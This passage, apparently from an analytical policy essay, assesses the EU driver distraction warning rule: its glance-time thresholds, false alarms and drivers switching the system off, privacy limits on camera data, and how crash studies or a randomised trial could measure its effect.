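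If warnings prevented a sixth of distraction crashes, they would prevent 1.7 to 5 percent of all crashes. The evidence that looking away is dangerous is much stronger than the evidence that a warning prevents crashes. In the field test of AttenD, for example, seven drivers looked back at the road no faster with the warnings than without them.

Laxton and colleagues found no conclusive evidence on how long a look away is too long, and no agreement in the industry about when to warn. Some studies treated drivers as distracted after two seconds, while manufacturers were still struggling to make their systems accurate at longer limits. An earlier report for the European Commission found one threshold for repeated glances: more than two seconds off the road within a six-second period. The 3.5-second limit is therefore best understood as a compromise between safety and what the technology could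 do, which fits the Commission's stated aim of "realistic and attainable" requirements.

A driver supervising automation may look up, see a hazard, and still wait for the car to deal with it, as some apparently did in Volvo's trials. Regulators have good evidence that drivers of partially automated cars respond to reminders, but they can't assume that preventing a look away will reduce crashes by the same amount as in manual driving.

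This matters more for Regulation 171 than for the distraction rule, which can leave partial automation to other systems. If regulators allow hands-free driving because a camera monitors the eyes, they are relying on the camera to make the driver's supervision effective.

### False alarms and switching off

The main practical objection is that needless warnings will annoy drivers until they ignore the system or switch it off. The long time limits reduce this risk. The EU system should also warn less often than Han and colleagues estimated for similar limits, because it only has to react to looks into the lower zone. But a system that misclassifies looks at the road as looks at the driver's lap could still give frequent false alarms, and the approval test wouldn't detect this.

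Stricter limits would catch more dangerous glances away from the road but irritate more drivers. The rule lets manufacturers partly avoid this conflict by adapting warnings to the road, the weather and the driver's behaviour. A car could warn earlier at a busy junction than on an empty motorway. The benefit depends on how well the car recognises the situation, and drivers may find a changing limit harder to understand.

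Few of the Subaru owners in Cox and colleagues' survey had switched their system off, but European drivers may behave differently because their cars also have speed warnings that come back on after being switched off. A driver who dislikes the speed warnings may get into the habit of silencing every warning before setting off.

Turning the system back on each time the car starts protects people who would otherwise switch it off once and forget, as well as people who share a car, but it does little to stop a driver who is determined to switch it off every time. If 20 percent of driving takes place with the warnings off, the safety benefit falls by at least 20 percent, and by more if the people who switch them off are the most distracted. This percentage would be more useful to know than how many new cars have the system, but I know of no published figure for the EU.

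Removing the off switch would leave drivers with no remedy for a camera that repeatedly misreads their faces, and some would probably cover it. The EU system has to show a failure signal if its sensor detects no light, but the car can still be driven. A better first step would be to limit false alarms and test systems on a wider range of drivers, because people are more likely to leave an accurate system on.

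### The dispute over privacy

Many people reasonably dislike having a camera pointed at their face whenever they drive. They may worry that an insurer, the police or the manufacturer will obtain the images, or that the camera will later be used for something else. Supporters reply that the system only needs to detect where the driver is looking at that moment, and can discard each image immediately afterwards.

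European law mostly takes the supporters' approach. The European Commission allows the distraction system to use camera images but not to rely on biometric data that identify the driver. The system may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to function, within a closed loop. The General Safety Regulation also bars third parties from accessing the data and requires that the data be deleted immediately after processing.

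These limits are strict as written, but they apply to the distraction system, not to every use of the camera. A manufacturer could, for example, use the same hardware to recognise the driver and adjust the seat. General data protection law would cover that, and it allows some uses that the distraction rule forbids. The testers' spot checks also concern the timing of warnings, and the list of required documents doesn't specifically include an account of what data leave the car. Privacy would be better protected if an independent laboratory also checked the data traffic.

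Strict deletion would make it harder for researchers to learn why warnings fail. Investigators could reconstruct the San Antonio driver's glances because the Ford had kept a record of them. A European system that deleted everything immediately would leave no such record. One compromise would be to save gaze directions from the last few seconds before a crash, without images and with legal safeguards on who can see them. This would require a clear legal basis, since the data would no longer serve only to warn the driver.

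### What crash data could show

As of early October 2026, no study seems to have measured the rule's effect on crashes since it began applying to all new cars in July. Three months is too short for such a study, because many of the cars registered since then have hardly been driven and official crash records take time to appear.

The phased introduction makes a useful study possible. New vehicle types needed the system from July 2024, while existing types had until July 2026. Researchers could compare crashes per kilometre before and after a model gained the system partway through production. Models that already had the system, or didn't yet have it, would show how crash rates were changing for other reasons.

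If the warnings prevent 3 percent of crashes, the comparison would need roughly 17,000 crashes in each group for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. If researchers could isolate the kinds of crash that follow a long look down, and the warnings prevent 10 percent of those, about 1,400 in each group would be enough.

Researchers would also have to account for other changes to the cars. Emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists became compulsory on the same dates as distraction warnings, so a fall in pedestrian crashes would be weak evidence that the warnings worked. Crashes in which a car drifts off the road would be more informative, provided its lane-keeping system hadn't changed at the same time. Some manufacturers also fitted cameras years before they had to, so researchers would need to know what equipment each car had and whether the driver had left it on.

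A randomised trial would avoid most of these problems. With owners' consent, manufacturers could silence the warnings in a random half of the volunteers' cars while the system continued to record long looks away. They would need an exemption from the approval and data rules. A trial of a few thousand cars would be large enough to establish within months whether warnings shorten or prevent long looks, but too small to detect an effect on crashes.

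Either study should record whether partial automation was on. Most driving is still manual, so crashes could fall overall even if monitoring had no benefit when drivers were supervising automation. A disappointing overall result also wouldn't prove that monitoring fails during partially automated driving, particularly because the distraction warning may be switched off then while a different system monitors the driver.
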